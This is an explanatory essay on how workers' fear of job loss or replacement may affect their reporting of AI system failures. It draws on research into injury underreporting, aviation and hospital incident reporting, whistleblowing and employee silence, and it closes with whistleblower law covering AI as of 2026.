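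Kreshpaj and colleagues could not tell whether the worker had kept quiet or the employer had failed to pass the report on. Employers play no part in the insurer's register, but it still contained a smaller share of precarious workers' untreated injuries (an estimated 33%) than of non-precarious workers' (41%). Employers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though precarious workers may simply be less familiar with the insurance.

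Fear can't explain the whole pattern either. People who earned more than twice the median income failed to report 21.9% of their injuries, about the same as those who earned less than 60% of the median. The researchers suggest that a minor injury may not stop a well-paid professional from working. Agency workers, whose jobs are often insecure, reported their injuries about as often as direct employees. Kreshpaj and colleagues also cite a small Canadian study that did not find more underreporting among temporary workers.

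### Asking workers what they left out

Registers don't record how secure people feel in their jobs, so psychologists have asked workers. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed 786 employees of 24 US organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones. They asked employees how many accidents they had had in a year and how many they had reported. Among people who felt secure, the two numbers were close. In both countries, the gap widened as insecurity increased.

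A later study by some of the same researchers casts some doubt on this result. In *Economic stress, emotional contagion and safety outcomes*, Petitta, Probst and colleagues surveyed 498 workers in the United States and 366 in Italy, measuring anxiety about job security separately from worry about money. Anxiety about job security had correlations of only 0.08 and 0.09 with underreporting, neither statistically significant. Worry about money did predict underreporting, more strongly in the United States than in Italy.

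This may still fit the incentive model, in which workers stay silent because of what they would lose if the firm dismissed them. Someone living from payday to payday would lose more. Money worries and job anxiety were also correlated, so part of the apparent effect of insecurity in other surveys may come from having no savings. At the airline, an agent with a mortgage and no savings would then be more likely to keep quiet about the assistant than an equally worried colleague who could manage for a year without pay.

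Studies disagree on whether temporary workers report accidents less accurately than permanent staff. Probst, Petitta and colleagues (2018), in *Moderating effects of contingent work on the relationship between job insecurity*, surveyed 1,228 employees in Italy. Among people who felt insecure, contingent workers, who have no permanent contract, followed safety rules less well and knew less about safety than permanent staff, but reported their accidents more accurately. Palali and van Ours inferred the opposite about reporting from Italian and Spanish accident records. Permanent workers may report less accurately because they have more to protect, while temporary workers who expect to leave anyway have less to lose. But temporary workers who hope for a renewal have a strong reason to stay silent, and the results may conflict because the studies mix these two groups of temporary workers.

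Fear is only one reason workers do not report injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies, in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The lowest figure comes from apprentice carpenters who answered about their whole lives, and the highest from nursing-home staff who had had back pain in the past three months and had not claimed compensation for it. Because these questions differ so much, the range is a poor guide to underreporting in any particular workplace. In the twelve studies that looked into reasons, some workers named fear, including fear of losing the job or of getting a reputation as a complainer. Workers also said that reporting took too long, that they did not know how to report, or that the injury was minor.

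Park and Yoon counted the reasons employees at a large Korean semiconductor company gave for not reporting muscle or joint pain. Of the 573 employees who gave reasons, 394 said that the pain was not serious, and 305 did not want to make it a big deal for their department and supervisors. Only 52 mentioned possible disadvantages in the future. The company was highly profitable and paid very well, so its employees may have felt unusually safe. But the survey also ran on the company's own intranet, and fewer than 12% of the employees who received it responded. Employees who were afraid to report pain may also have been afraid to explain why in their employer's survey.

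### Why the surveys and the registers disagree

A 2% fall in accident reports in Austria seems small next to the widening gap that Probst and colleagues found. This is partly because the Austrian researchers could see how many people a firm had let go, but not who felt threatened. A worker with rare skills may ignore layoffs, while another may panic over a rumour at a firm that has dismissed nobody. Using dismissals to measure fear will therefore usually underestimate its effect.

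The Austrian records and the surveys also cover different kinds of accidents. The average moderate accident in Austria kept a man off work for twelve and a half days, which is hard to hide from an employer. Surveys also include cuts and near-falls, which are easier to hide. Kyung and colleagues describe a Michigan study in which 74% of workers with a diagnosed strain injury had not claimed compensation, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than a week of work. If fear mainly discourages workers from reporting injuries that are easy to hide, the Austrian records leave out most of its effect.

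But surveys can also exaggerate the link between job insecurity and under-reporting. The same person describes both their insecurity and their unreported accidents, usually in one sitting. Someone who resents their employer may overstate both, which produces a correlation even if insecurity has no influence on reporting, a problem researchers call common-method bias. People also forget minor accidents and may be unsure months later whether they told anyone. In *Comparing recall vs. recognition measures of accident under-reporting*, Probst, Petitta and Barbaranelli set out to test how well survey questions based on free recall and on recognition work.

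A widening gap between accidents and reports can also be misleading. Probst and colleagues found that insecure workers had more accidents. Suppose everyone reports half of their accidents. A secure worker who has two accidents leaves one unreported, and an insecure worker who has six leaves three. The insecure worker's gap is three times as large, but the reporting rate is the same. To show that insecurity discourages reporting, a study has to compare the share of accidents people report, not just the number they leave out.

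The Swedish registers avoid most of these problems, although they measure precarious employment rather than fear. About 77% of precarious workers' injuries reached at least one register, compared with 85% of non-precarious workers' injuries, a relative difference of 9%. If the airline's agents normally report 60 of every 100 failures they notice, a 2% drop would leave about 59 reports and a 9% drop about 55. A manager would hardly notice either drop in a monthly total. A drop from 60 to 30 would be far larger than anything in the Austrian or Swedish records.

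### What carries over to AI failures

The accident research applies most directly when an AI system injures the person working beside it, such as a warehouse worker bruised by a robot, but most AI failures harm someone else.

An injured worker can gain a lot from reporting. In Austria, the employer has to keep paying an injured worker for eight to ten weeks, and insurance covers the treatment. The airline agent gets no compensation for reporting the wrong refund rule, so it may take less fear to keep the agent silent.

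The law is also more likely to protect a worker who reports an injury than one who reports an AI failure. Radulescu and Robson note that most countries prohibit employers from dismissing someone for reporting a workplace injury. Such laws might help the warehouse worker, but they are unlikely to cover an agent who complains that a chatbot gets refunds wrong. Workers hid injuries despite this protection, so workers without it may be even more cautious about reporting AI failures.

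An accident report can make the worker look accident-prone, while a report about an AI assistant blames a machine, which could make it easier to file. But the employer bought the machine, and the manager who receives the report may have recommended it. Whether it is safer to report an injury or criticise the software will therefore depend on the manager. No study appears to have tested whether people who report AI failures are more likely to lose their jobs, as Boone and colleagues did for accidents.

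The biggest gap concerns false reports. A worker who fears a recession gains nothing by inventing an accident, since doing so won't end the recession and may put them first in line for dismissal. Fear therefore reduces both true and false accident reports. But a worker who fears replacement by an AI system may hope that complaints will delay it, so fear could increase false reports of AI failures. The accident studies don't estimate this effect, and adjusting their underreporting figures to include it would be guesswork.

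Severity is also a less reliable guide to whether an employer will learn of an AI failure. Serious injuries usually come to light because someone ends up in hospital, but a serious AI failure can leave no trace that the employer would see. If the assistant wrongly tells a caller that they have no right to a refund, the caller may just hang up and lose the money. Employers that want a benchmark like the one that deaths provide will need failures they learn about whether or not workers report them, such as those that customers complain about. If agents report fewer failures during layoffs but customers complain about the assistant as often as before, the agents are probably reporting a smaller share of the failures they see.

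## Error and near-miss reporting in aviation and hospitals

Accident registers mostly record harm to the person who reports it. Pilots and nurses also report errors that endangered someone else, and they often have to admit their own part in them. Their position is closer to that of the airline agent who has read a wrong refund rule to a customer. Aviation and medicine have spent decades trying to get people to report such errors, including near misses.

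### How pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the news only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists this among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in US aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes people who break its rules, it arranged for NASA to receive the reports.

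Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. The pilot describes the mistake on an online or paper form, with a name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it. The analysts group reports about the same event, choose some for detailed study, and may phone the pilot to clarify what happened. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. The coded version goes into a public database.

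Once the strip is gone, nobody can ask the pilot another question or see that the same person has filed twenty complaints about the same aircraft.

The pilot also gets some immunity, on terms set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not use the report to punish anyone. It may still hear about the climb from another source, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke the rules. Even then it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that:

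- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip, which NASA has stamped with the date, is the proof.

NASA's confidentiality protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with names attached. A pilot who reports a collision therefore does not get the protection given for reporting a near miss. According to the FAA, nobody has ever breached the confidentiality of the reports under NASA's management.

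In 2023 the system received 106,087 reports, or about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month when it began. By the end of that year it had received over two million in total. From 2014 to 2023 NASA sent out roughly one alert for every 600 reports.

Reports have increased 22-fold since the 1970s because there are more flights, people can file online, and some airlines forward copies of reports from their own internal systems, not because flying has become 22 times as dangerous. In 2020 the number of reports dropped by 39%, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many planes. An encyclopedia entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. Immunity probably skews it further, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody did.

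The reports are much better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how often it occurs. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway. One clear report could have been enough to prompt that change. If reporters are honest, the number of separate events they describe is also the minimum number that happened. That minimum is less reliable for reports about an AI assistant, because some workers may have a reason to invent failures.

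### Why hospital staff stay silent

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly in imitation of aviation, but with less success. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of 3,782 nurses, more than half of them from the Middle East. Nurses feared discipline, lawsuits and colleagues' anger, and in several studies they feared losing their jobs. In one study, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it.

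Many nurses also did not know what to report or how. In an Ethiopian study, 43% did not know where to find the form or how to submit it. In another study, 52% thought only serious medication errors were worth reporting. Nurses often regarded near misses as routine. An agent who sees the assistant get something wrong every day may also regard its errors as routine, whether or not they expect it to replace them.

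Nurses' stated intentions are a poor guide to how often they report errors. In one of the reviewed studies, 84% said they would not hide an error out of self-interest, but respondents may have given the answer that sounded best. Smit and Peddle cite estimates that clinicians report between 1% and 50% of incidents, so there is no reliable hospital reporting rate to apply to AI failures.

Rank also matters among doctors. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* reports that 60% of surveyed surgical residents (doctors still in training) did not think staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone in authority did something unsafe. Only 20% thought those in authority were open to staff's safety concerns. Anonymity is also hard to maintain during an investigation, since the details of an incident can reveal who reported it.

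Fear can keep whole subjects out of incident reports. Staff interviewed for *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, considered conflict between colleagues important to patients' safety, but it rarely appeared in the incident reports. If call-centre staff never report passing on an AI assistant's mistakes to customers, this may also be because they don't want to admit it.

### Better-led units with more recorded errors

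Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, investigated whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. The error rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about how their unit worked.

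Edmondson expected fewer errors in units with better leadership, but found more. Staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching correlated with the error rate at 0.74. Adjusting for how ill the patients were did not remove the pattern.

Her explanation was that people in better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that chart review also found. Adverse drug reactions that involved no mistake, and so gave nobody anything to hide, were unrelated to leadership. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her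 feel "on trial".

Eight units are too few to be confident that correlations of 0.79 and 0.31 really differ. Staff's stated willingness to report errors, a more direct measure, correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those that somebody detected. Better teams may also notice more errors, since they intercepted more before they reached a patient. Later research supports the general idea. AHRQ PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) describes a survey of over 650 nurses and nurse managers in which inclusive leadership and a sense of safety mattered for speaking up.

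Suppose one of the airline's call centres reports 70 failures of the assistant in a month and another of the same size reports 20. The assistant may be no worse at the first, where agents might just have a supervisor they trust. The airline can check this more easily than a hospital could. If both centres use the same assistant and take similar calls, the assistant's true failure rate should be about the same at both, so most of the difference must come from how agents notice and report failures.

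### Fixing the problem and moving on

Even staff with nothing to fear often tell nobody about a failure. *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 were problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment.

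For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient and nothing more. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift, so she took some from another unit. That left the other unit with less, and the people responsible for supplying linen did not learn of the shortage. Only 7% of the nurses' responses drew attention to what had gone wrong, even though the researchers counted any mention of it to someone who might be able to help.

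Most of the nurses interviewed enjoyed solving problems by themselves. The nurses had little spare time, and 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own. Asking for help could make them look incompetent. Tucker and Edmondson argue that hospitals would learn more from a "noisy complainer" who fixes the problem and also tells the manager about it, but managers tend to prefer employees who don't bother them.

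An agent who corrects the assistant's mistakes without telling anyone hides them in the same way. Suppose again that the assistant gets 200 of 10,000 answers wrong, and that the agents notice 100 of these and correct them before they reach callers. If the agents report 7% of the mistakes they notice, the airline receives seven reports. The other 100 wrong answers reach customers. Even if every one of those customers complains, the error rate calculated from complaints is 1%, half the true rate. If the airline then lets the assistant talk to customers directly, they will receive twice as many wrong answers, because agents will no longer be there to correct them.

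Airline agents who correct an AI's mistakes without reporting them can help make the case for their own replacement. An agent who understands this has an honest reason to report every correction, since the reports are evidence that the airline still needs someone to check the AI's answers. Whether agents think this way is unknown.

The 7% figure for nurses comes from a small study, and a missing sheet is easier to notice than a wrong refund rule. But the nurses stayed silent mostly because they were busy and used to coping, so a low number of reports does not by itself indicate fear.

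### Just culture and feedback

Hospitals have tried to reduce fear of blame by adopting a "just culture", which separates honest mistakes from reckless or deliberate ones. Managers support and coach a nurse who misreads a label, but one who knowingly skips a safety check can expect consequences. The FAA draws a similar line when it grants immunity only for inadvertent violations. At the airline, an agent who reads out a plausible but wrong rule would get help, while one who knowingly passes on a false answer could face discipline.

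In practice the line is hard to draw, because people judge a mistake more harshly when it ends badly. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias by showing participants the same incidents with different outcomes for the patient. If managers judge agents by what the customer lost, agents will have the most reason to hide the errors that harm customers most.

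Smit and Peddle cite research linking a just culture to more reporting, and *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* does too. A hospital that introduces a just culture should therefore expect its recorded errors to rise. A director who treats the rise as a sign of worse care may abandon the policy just as it starts to work.

People also want to know what became of their reports. Hölzing, Rumpf and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents*, cite earlier work suggesting that when staff get no feedback, hospitals receive fewer, less varied and lower-quality reports. A nurse interviewed for *The long way ahead to achieve an effective patient safety culture* had sent in many forms and heard nothing back. A nurse quoted by Tucker and Edmondson said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and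 now no one bothers trying."

NASA has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports since 1979, and reporting has grown enormously since then. But pilots have had immunity throughout, so the growth does not show how much the newsletter contributed. Most of the evidence on feedback is of this kind or comes from staff interviews, rather than from experiments in which some people hear back and others don't.

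Feedback might also have a different effect on someone who fears replacement. When a nurse's report leads to clearer labels, she gets a safer ward to work in. A customer service agent who learns that his report helped the AI assistant handle refunds correctly may worry that he has made himself easier to replace, and decide not to help again.

### Reports as weapons

Reporting systems can also attract too many reports, or reports filed for another purpose. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* describes a hospital that trained staff to recognise adverse events and received more reports, including many nonessential ones that burdened the system. In *When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive* (2020), three experts read 513 patient-safety reports and judged that 25% blamed an individual, often over communication or a colleague's behaviour. A report that blames someone can still be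 true, so the 25% figure does not estimate how many reports were false.

Some staff in Britain's National Health Service use the name of their reporting software, Datix, as a threat, as in Patient Safety Learning's *I'm going to Datix you*. *Weaponised incident reporting and what to do to prevent it* jokes that nurses could be "Datixed" over their eyebrows or for eating a colleague's chocolates. In South Africa, someone interviewed for *Barriers to implementing patient safety incident reporting and learning guidelines* had seen hospital departments threaten each other with reports.

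It is unclear how often reporting systems are misused. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* (Moore, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 US surgeons about anonymous reports and formal reviews of their work. Of the 112 who answered a question about problems with the system, 68% selected misuse. But the researchers recruited surgeons through one investigator's email contacts and social media. Four-fifths of the respondents had been the subject of a report, and people who have faced a complaint are more likely than others to think complaints are unfair.

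Those reports mostly targeted people, so pilots' reports about equipment are a closer parallel to complaints about an AI system. In 2012, a bankruptcy judge allowed American Airlines to impose contract terms that its pilots had rejected. Time reported that flights were then late or cancelled because of an unusual increase in maintenance write-ups, which are defects that pilots record and someone has to address before takeoff. The airline said many came at departure time. *American Airlines threatens to take pilot union to court* (Fredericks, 2012) reported that an executive accused some pilots of "an unlawful, concerted effort to damage the company".

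This was the company's account, and the defects may all have been real. Pilots probably have some discretion over when to write up a minor fault, and a pilot who is angry with the airline might use it differently. Anyone checking each write-up would then find nothing false, because only their number and timing would change. Agents could likewise ignore an AI assistant's clumsy wording for months, then start reporting every instance once the airline announces job cuts. If they described each one accurately, this would not be overreporting, but the total would still rise.

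### Fear of blame and fear of replacement

The pilots in that dispute were angry about their contract and did not think the planes would replace them. Few people who report errors in aviation or hospitals expect equipment to take their jobs. A pilot who reports a faulty instrument gets a safer plane and keeps the job of flying it. The nurses who feared for their jobs were afraid of being dismissed for making an error or reporting one, not of being replaced by equipment.

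Reporting systems in aviation and hospitals try to reduce the fear of blame. If the FAA promises not to suspend a pilot who climbed too high, the pilot has much less to fear from reporting it. An airline can also promise not to punish a customer service agent who read out the wrong refund rule from an AI assistant, but the agent may still believe that the assistant will take over the job once it is repaired. Removing the agent's name from the report does not change that belief.

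Trusted managers may also have less influence over the fear of being replaced than over the fear of blame. In Edmondson's most open unit, the nurse manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential and could do a lot to create one. A call-centre supervisor can decide how to treat an agent's mistake, but someone else usually decides whether to cut jobs. An open supervisor might therefore get agents to report what they now withhold for fear of blame, without changing what they report or exaggerate because they fear being replaced.

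## Whistleblowing and employee silence

Suppose an agent does report the wrong refund rule. The supervisor agrees that the assistant is wrong and passes the report up. A month later the assistant still gives callers the same answer, because a manager has worked out that paying the few customers who complain costs less than taking the assistant offline. If the agent reported the problem again, the report would be about a manager who knowingly lets the airline mislead its customers, and no longer only about a faulty answer.

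### When a failure becomes wrongdoing

A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. In a routine report, a worker describes a system's error to people who usually want to hear about it, whereas a whistleblower accuses someone who has strong reason to deny the accusation and often has power over the whistleblower's job. If the people in charge won't act or are at fault, the whistleblower may have to go to a regulator or a journalist.

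An AI failure becomes wrongdoing when the people responsible know of a dangerous or unlawful fault and keep the system running, or hide the fault from those it could hurt. A failure that takes everyone by surprise is not wrongdoing, even if it is dangerous. A hospital that keeps using a triage tool after nurses have shown that it misses sepsis is probably committing wrongdoing.

Whistleblowing therefore often depends on earlier routine reports. If no agent ever tells the airline about the refund rule, its managers can truthfully say they didn't know.

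Fear of replacement may also affect routine reports and complaints to a regulator differently. A routine report helps developers fix the assistant, which the agent may not want. A complaint to a regulator could force the airline to withdraw the assistant, which the agent may want very much, but filing one carries a greater personal risk.

### Deciding to blow the whistle

*Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, describes whistleblowing as a series of decisions. An employee first decides whether what they saw was wrong. They then decide whether to report it, based on how serious it is, whether anyone is likely to stop it, and what they might lose by reporting it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the wrongdoing and whether to punish the employee.

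With AI systems, even the first decision can be difficult. An agent who hears the assistant repeat the wrong rule in March cannot easily tell whether managers ignored the February report or developers tried and failed to fix the problem.

Much of the research relies on what people say they would do in an imagined case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had done so. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, also found differences between intended and actual whistleblowing among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. People underestimated how much retaliation would affect them. As with nurses, fewer agents will probably report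 a dangerous fault than say they would, especially when jobs are at risk.

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation vary widely. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought that others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct experienced retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. The true rate is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years. These figures depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as retaliation, which can range from being snubbed to being dismissed. They also rely on whistleblowers' own accounts of why they were treated badly.

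That account is especially uncertain during job cuts. If the airline dismisses 20 of its 100 agents, a dismissed agent who had complained about the assistant may never find out whether the complaint was the reason. A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can also disguise the dismissal as part of the cuts. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the context may be the best predictor of retaliation, so two agents who make the same complaint at different companies could face very different risks.

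### Why people keep quiet

Most employees who keep a problem to themselves never consider going to a regulator. Researchers define employee silence as deliberately withholding information or concerns that the organisation could use, and "voice" as volunteering ideas or concerns. Breevaart, Lopez Bohle and colleagues point out in *Voice and silence as immediate consequences of job insecurity* that an employee can show little of either. An agent who has noticed no errors, for example, has nothing to report or withhold.

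*Employee Silence and Organizational Trust* (Kunasz, 2025) describes four motives for silence that earlier researchers identified. Employees may keep quiet because they think nothing will change (acquiescent silence), because they fear the consequences (defensive silence), or because they want to protect other people (prosocial silence). They may also do so to avoid extra work or to protect their own advantage, for example by withholding what they know (opportunistic silence).

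An agent who hides the assistant's faults so that the airline will still need human agents fits this last category. Many studies measure only the other three. Researchers who ask agents whether they fear punishment could therefore find very little fear in a call centre where many are withholding reports to protect their jobs. Hiding knowledge is similar behaviour, and Li and Sun cite earlier research in which employees who saw AI as a threat to their careers were more likely to do it.

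Kunasz surveyed 426 people in north-western Poland in 2021. Those who trusted their employer more reported less opportunistic silence, but trust had no significant link with defensive silence. If the same is true of AI failures, employees who believe what their employer says about their future may report more of them. The evidence for this is thin, because the survey did not ask about fear of AI and trust accounted for only 11% of the variation in opportunistic silence. The scale used to measure opportunistic silence also had rather low internal consistency.

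Kunasz also suggests that employees might cover up an AI system's errors as they do a colleague's. That seems unlikely if they expect the system to replace them, though they might still protect the colleague who set it up.

Organisational researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can also be collective. In Kunasz's summary, managers who fear negative feedback create structures that discourage it, and employees come to share a belief that speaking up is risky and won't change anything. A promise not to punish anyone addresses only the belief that speaking up is risky.

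UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) summarises research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan in which people who felt powerless were silent more often, and those who thought the recipient was open to hearing from them were silent less often. Call-centre agents may find their supervisor approachable and still think that neither of them can influence a system that head office bought.

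### Does job insecurity make people speak up?

Researchers have made opposite predictions about how job insecurity affects speaking up. Breevaart and colleagues quote Morrison's expectation that insecurity would make speaking up seem riskier and so encourage silence. But Sverke, Låstad and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* that insecure employees may also work harder to show that they deserve to keep their jobs. Offering ideas is one way to do that. The accident research also suggested that employees who are sure of losing their jobs have little to protect by staying silent.

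Kunasz applies the first two predictions to AI. Employees who fear replacement may say less because they are afraid of being fired, an argument Kunasz takes from Cheng, Zhang and Wang's (2025) study of silence among frontline service employees. Or they may speak up to show their competence, a prediction Kunasz bases partly on Lin and He (2024).

*Speaking up when feeling job insecure* (Schreurs, Guenter and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest evidence that job insecurity is linked to silence. It surveyed 232 employees whose organisations were going through changes, most of them in the United Kingdom and the United States. The more insecure people felt, the less they said they spoke up, with a correlation of −0.42. After controls for other factors, such as how far work groups encouraged suggestions, people one standard deviation more insecure than average rated how much they spoke up about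 a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale.

People who respond strongly to rewards also spoke up less when they felt insecure, although the link was weaker. Schreurs and colleagues had expected them to speak up more, because they would see a chance to stand out. A strong sensitivity to punishment made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to make insecure people even quieter.

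Like the accident surveys, this one is open to common-method bias, and the researchers' own tests suggested that it had affected the answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since employees may feel more secure because their ideas are welcome. More than half of the respondents were supervisors, managers or directors, who are in a different position from a call-centre agent.

Breevaart and colleagues avoided part of this problem by surveying the same 97 employees in Chile, all part-time MBA students, every Friday for five weeks. In weeks when people felt less secure in their jobs, they did not speak up significantly less or hold back significantly more. They did feel less free, competent and connected to others at work, and in weeks when they felt this way, they spoke up less and held back more. But this indirect link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis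 also allowed insecurity to affect voice and silence directly. The participants were quite secure, with an average insecurity of 1.8 out of 5, so the study provides little evidence about people who expect to be dismissed soon.

Yüce-Selvi, Sümer and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions*, asked 245 employees in Türkiye what they would do if they felt their jobs were insecure. Those who thought many of their colleagues were worried about losing their jobs were no more or less likely to say they would speak up, but they were more likely to say they would neglect their work, for example by coming in late. If employees also neglect to check the assistant's answers, they will report fewer failures without deciding to withhold any.

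Earlier findings are also mixed. Breevaart and colleagues cite one study in which employees who felt insecure about their jobs spoke up more, others in which they spoke up less, and one that found no direct link.

Sverke and colleagues combined studies of how job insecurity relates to performance at work. Insecure employees generally performed worse, whether they rated themselves or their supervisors rated them. The link was weaker in countries with strong social protection, which fits the injury model's idea that people respond less to the threat of dismissal when they would lose less by it. But the analysis did not treat voice as a separate outcome, so it supports the prediction of silence only indirectly.

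The relationship may also be nonlinear. In pooled data, employees' voluntary efforts for their organisation decline as job insecurity rises, then increase again when insecurity is very high. Some of the most insecure agents may therefore be trying to save their jobs by being helpful. They would probably avoid criticising software that their manager chose, unless the manager has made it clear that such criticism is welcome.

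Conditions at work can also offset insecurity. In *Speaking up under constraints*, a study of young construction workers, job insecurity was common among those who kept quiet about safety. But some insecure workers who felt safe taking interpersonal risks, had control over their work and were skilled at office politics still spoke up a lot. Call-centre agents who follow a script, with software timing their calls, are likely to have less control over their work.

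On balance, these studies suggest that job insecurity makes people speak up somewhat less, but they mostly measure suggestions for improvement. A customer service agent who suggests a better way to handle refunds looks keen, but one who reports that the AI assistant misleads customers may not, so insecurity could discourage such reports more than it discourages suggestions. None of the studies measures false complaints.

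### Mixed motives

Miceli and Near estimated in 1997 that whistleblowers may seek some benefit for themselves in nearly half of all cases. An agent who tells a regulator about the refund rule may want to protect customers and also hope that the regulator will stop the airline from using the assistant. The second motive doesn't make the agent's screenshots less accurate.

The law often treats motive similarly. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, and its preamble states that their motives are irrelevant. The United Kingdom required good faith until 2013. Whistleblowers who report in bad faith can now still be protected, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%. Under either approach, an agent who fears replacement can qualify for protection.

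An agent who exaggerates takes a bigger risk. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports. An agent who saw the wrong refund rule three times but tells the regulator it happened 300 times has no reasonable grounds for the higher number. A complaint that the assistant is "unreliable" may not be protected either, because it identifies no breach of the law. Agents who want legal protection therefore have a reason to give dates and attach evidence, even if a vaguer complaint would do more to delay the assistant.

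These laws could also encourage some reports that workers would not otherwise make. Under the Directive, if a dismissed whistleblower goes to court, the court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. An agent who expects job cuts in June could therefore gain a stronger legal position by reporting a breach in May. The airline can still make the agent redundant if it can show that it chose people for reasons other than the report. The airline will probably suspect the report's timing, even if the report is true.

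### Who has legal protection in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It applies through national laws and protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. Workers at companies that use AI but don't develop it can also qualify, such as an airline agent whose employer uses an AI assistant. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has had a dedicated channel for tips since November 2025.

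To be protected, the agent still has to report a breach of the law, not just a failure. Giving a caller the wrong refund rule doesn't in itself violate the AI Act, but it might violate consumer law, which the Directive also covers, particularly if managers know about it and do nothing. The AI Act places the most requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of those requirements, and a company can't breach them before they apply.

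California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and is much narrower. It applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, and its whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the Act or dangers arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover most of the developers' own staff or workers at other companies, such as airlines.

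An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to the agent. It protects employees in general if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that the protection applies even if the person who receives the report already knew about the violation, which matters when managers have known about a fault for months.

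US federal law has no equivalent for private-sector employees in general. Protection depends on the industry and the subject of the report. A federal law from 2000 protects airline employees who report violations of air safety rules. It could cover a mechanic who reports that an AI system is approving unsafe repairs, but not a customer service agent who reports that an AI system is giving wrong answers about refunds.

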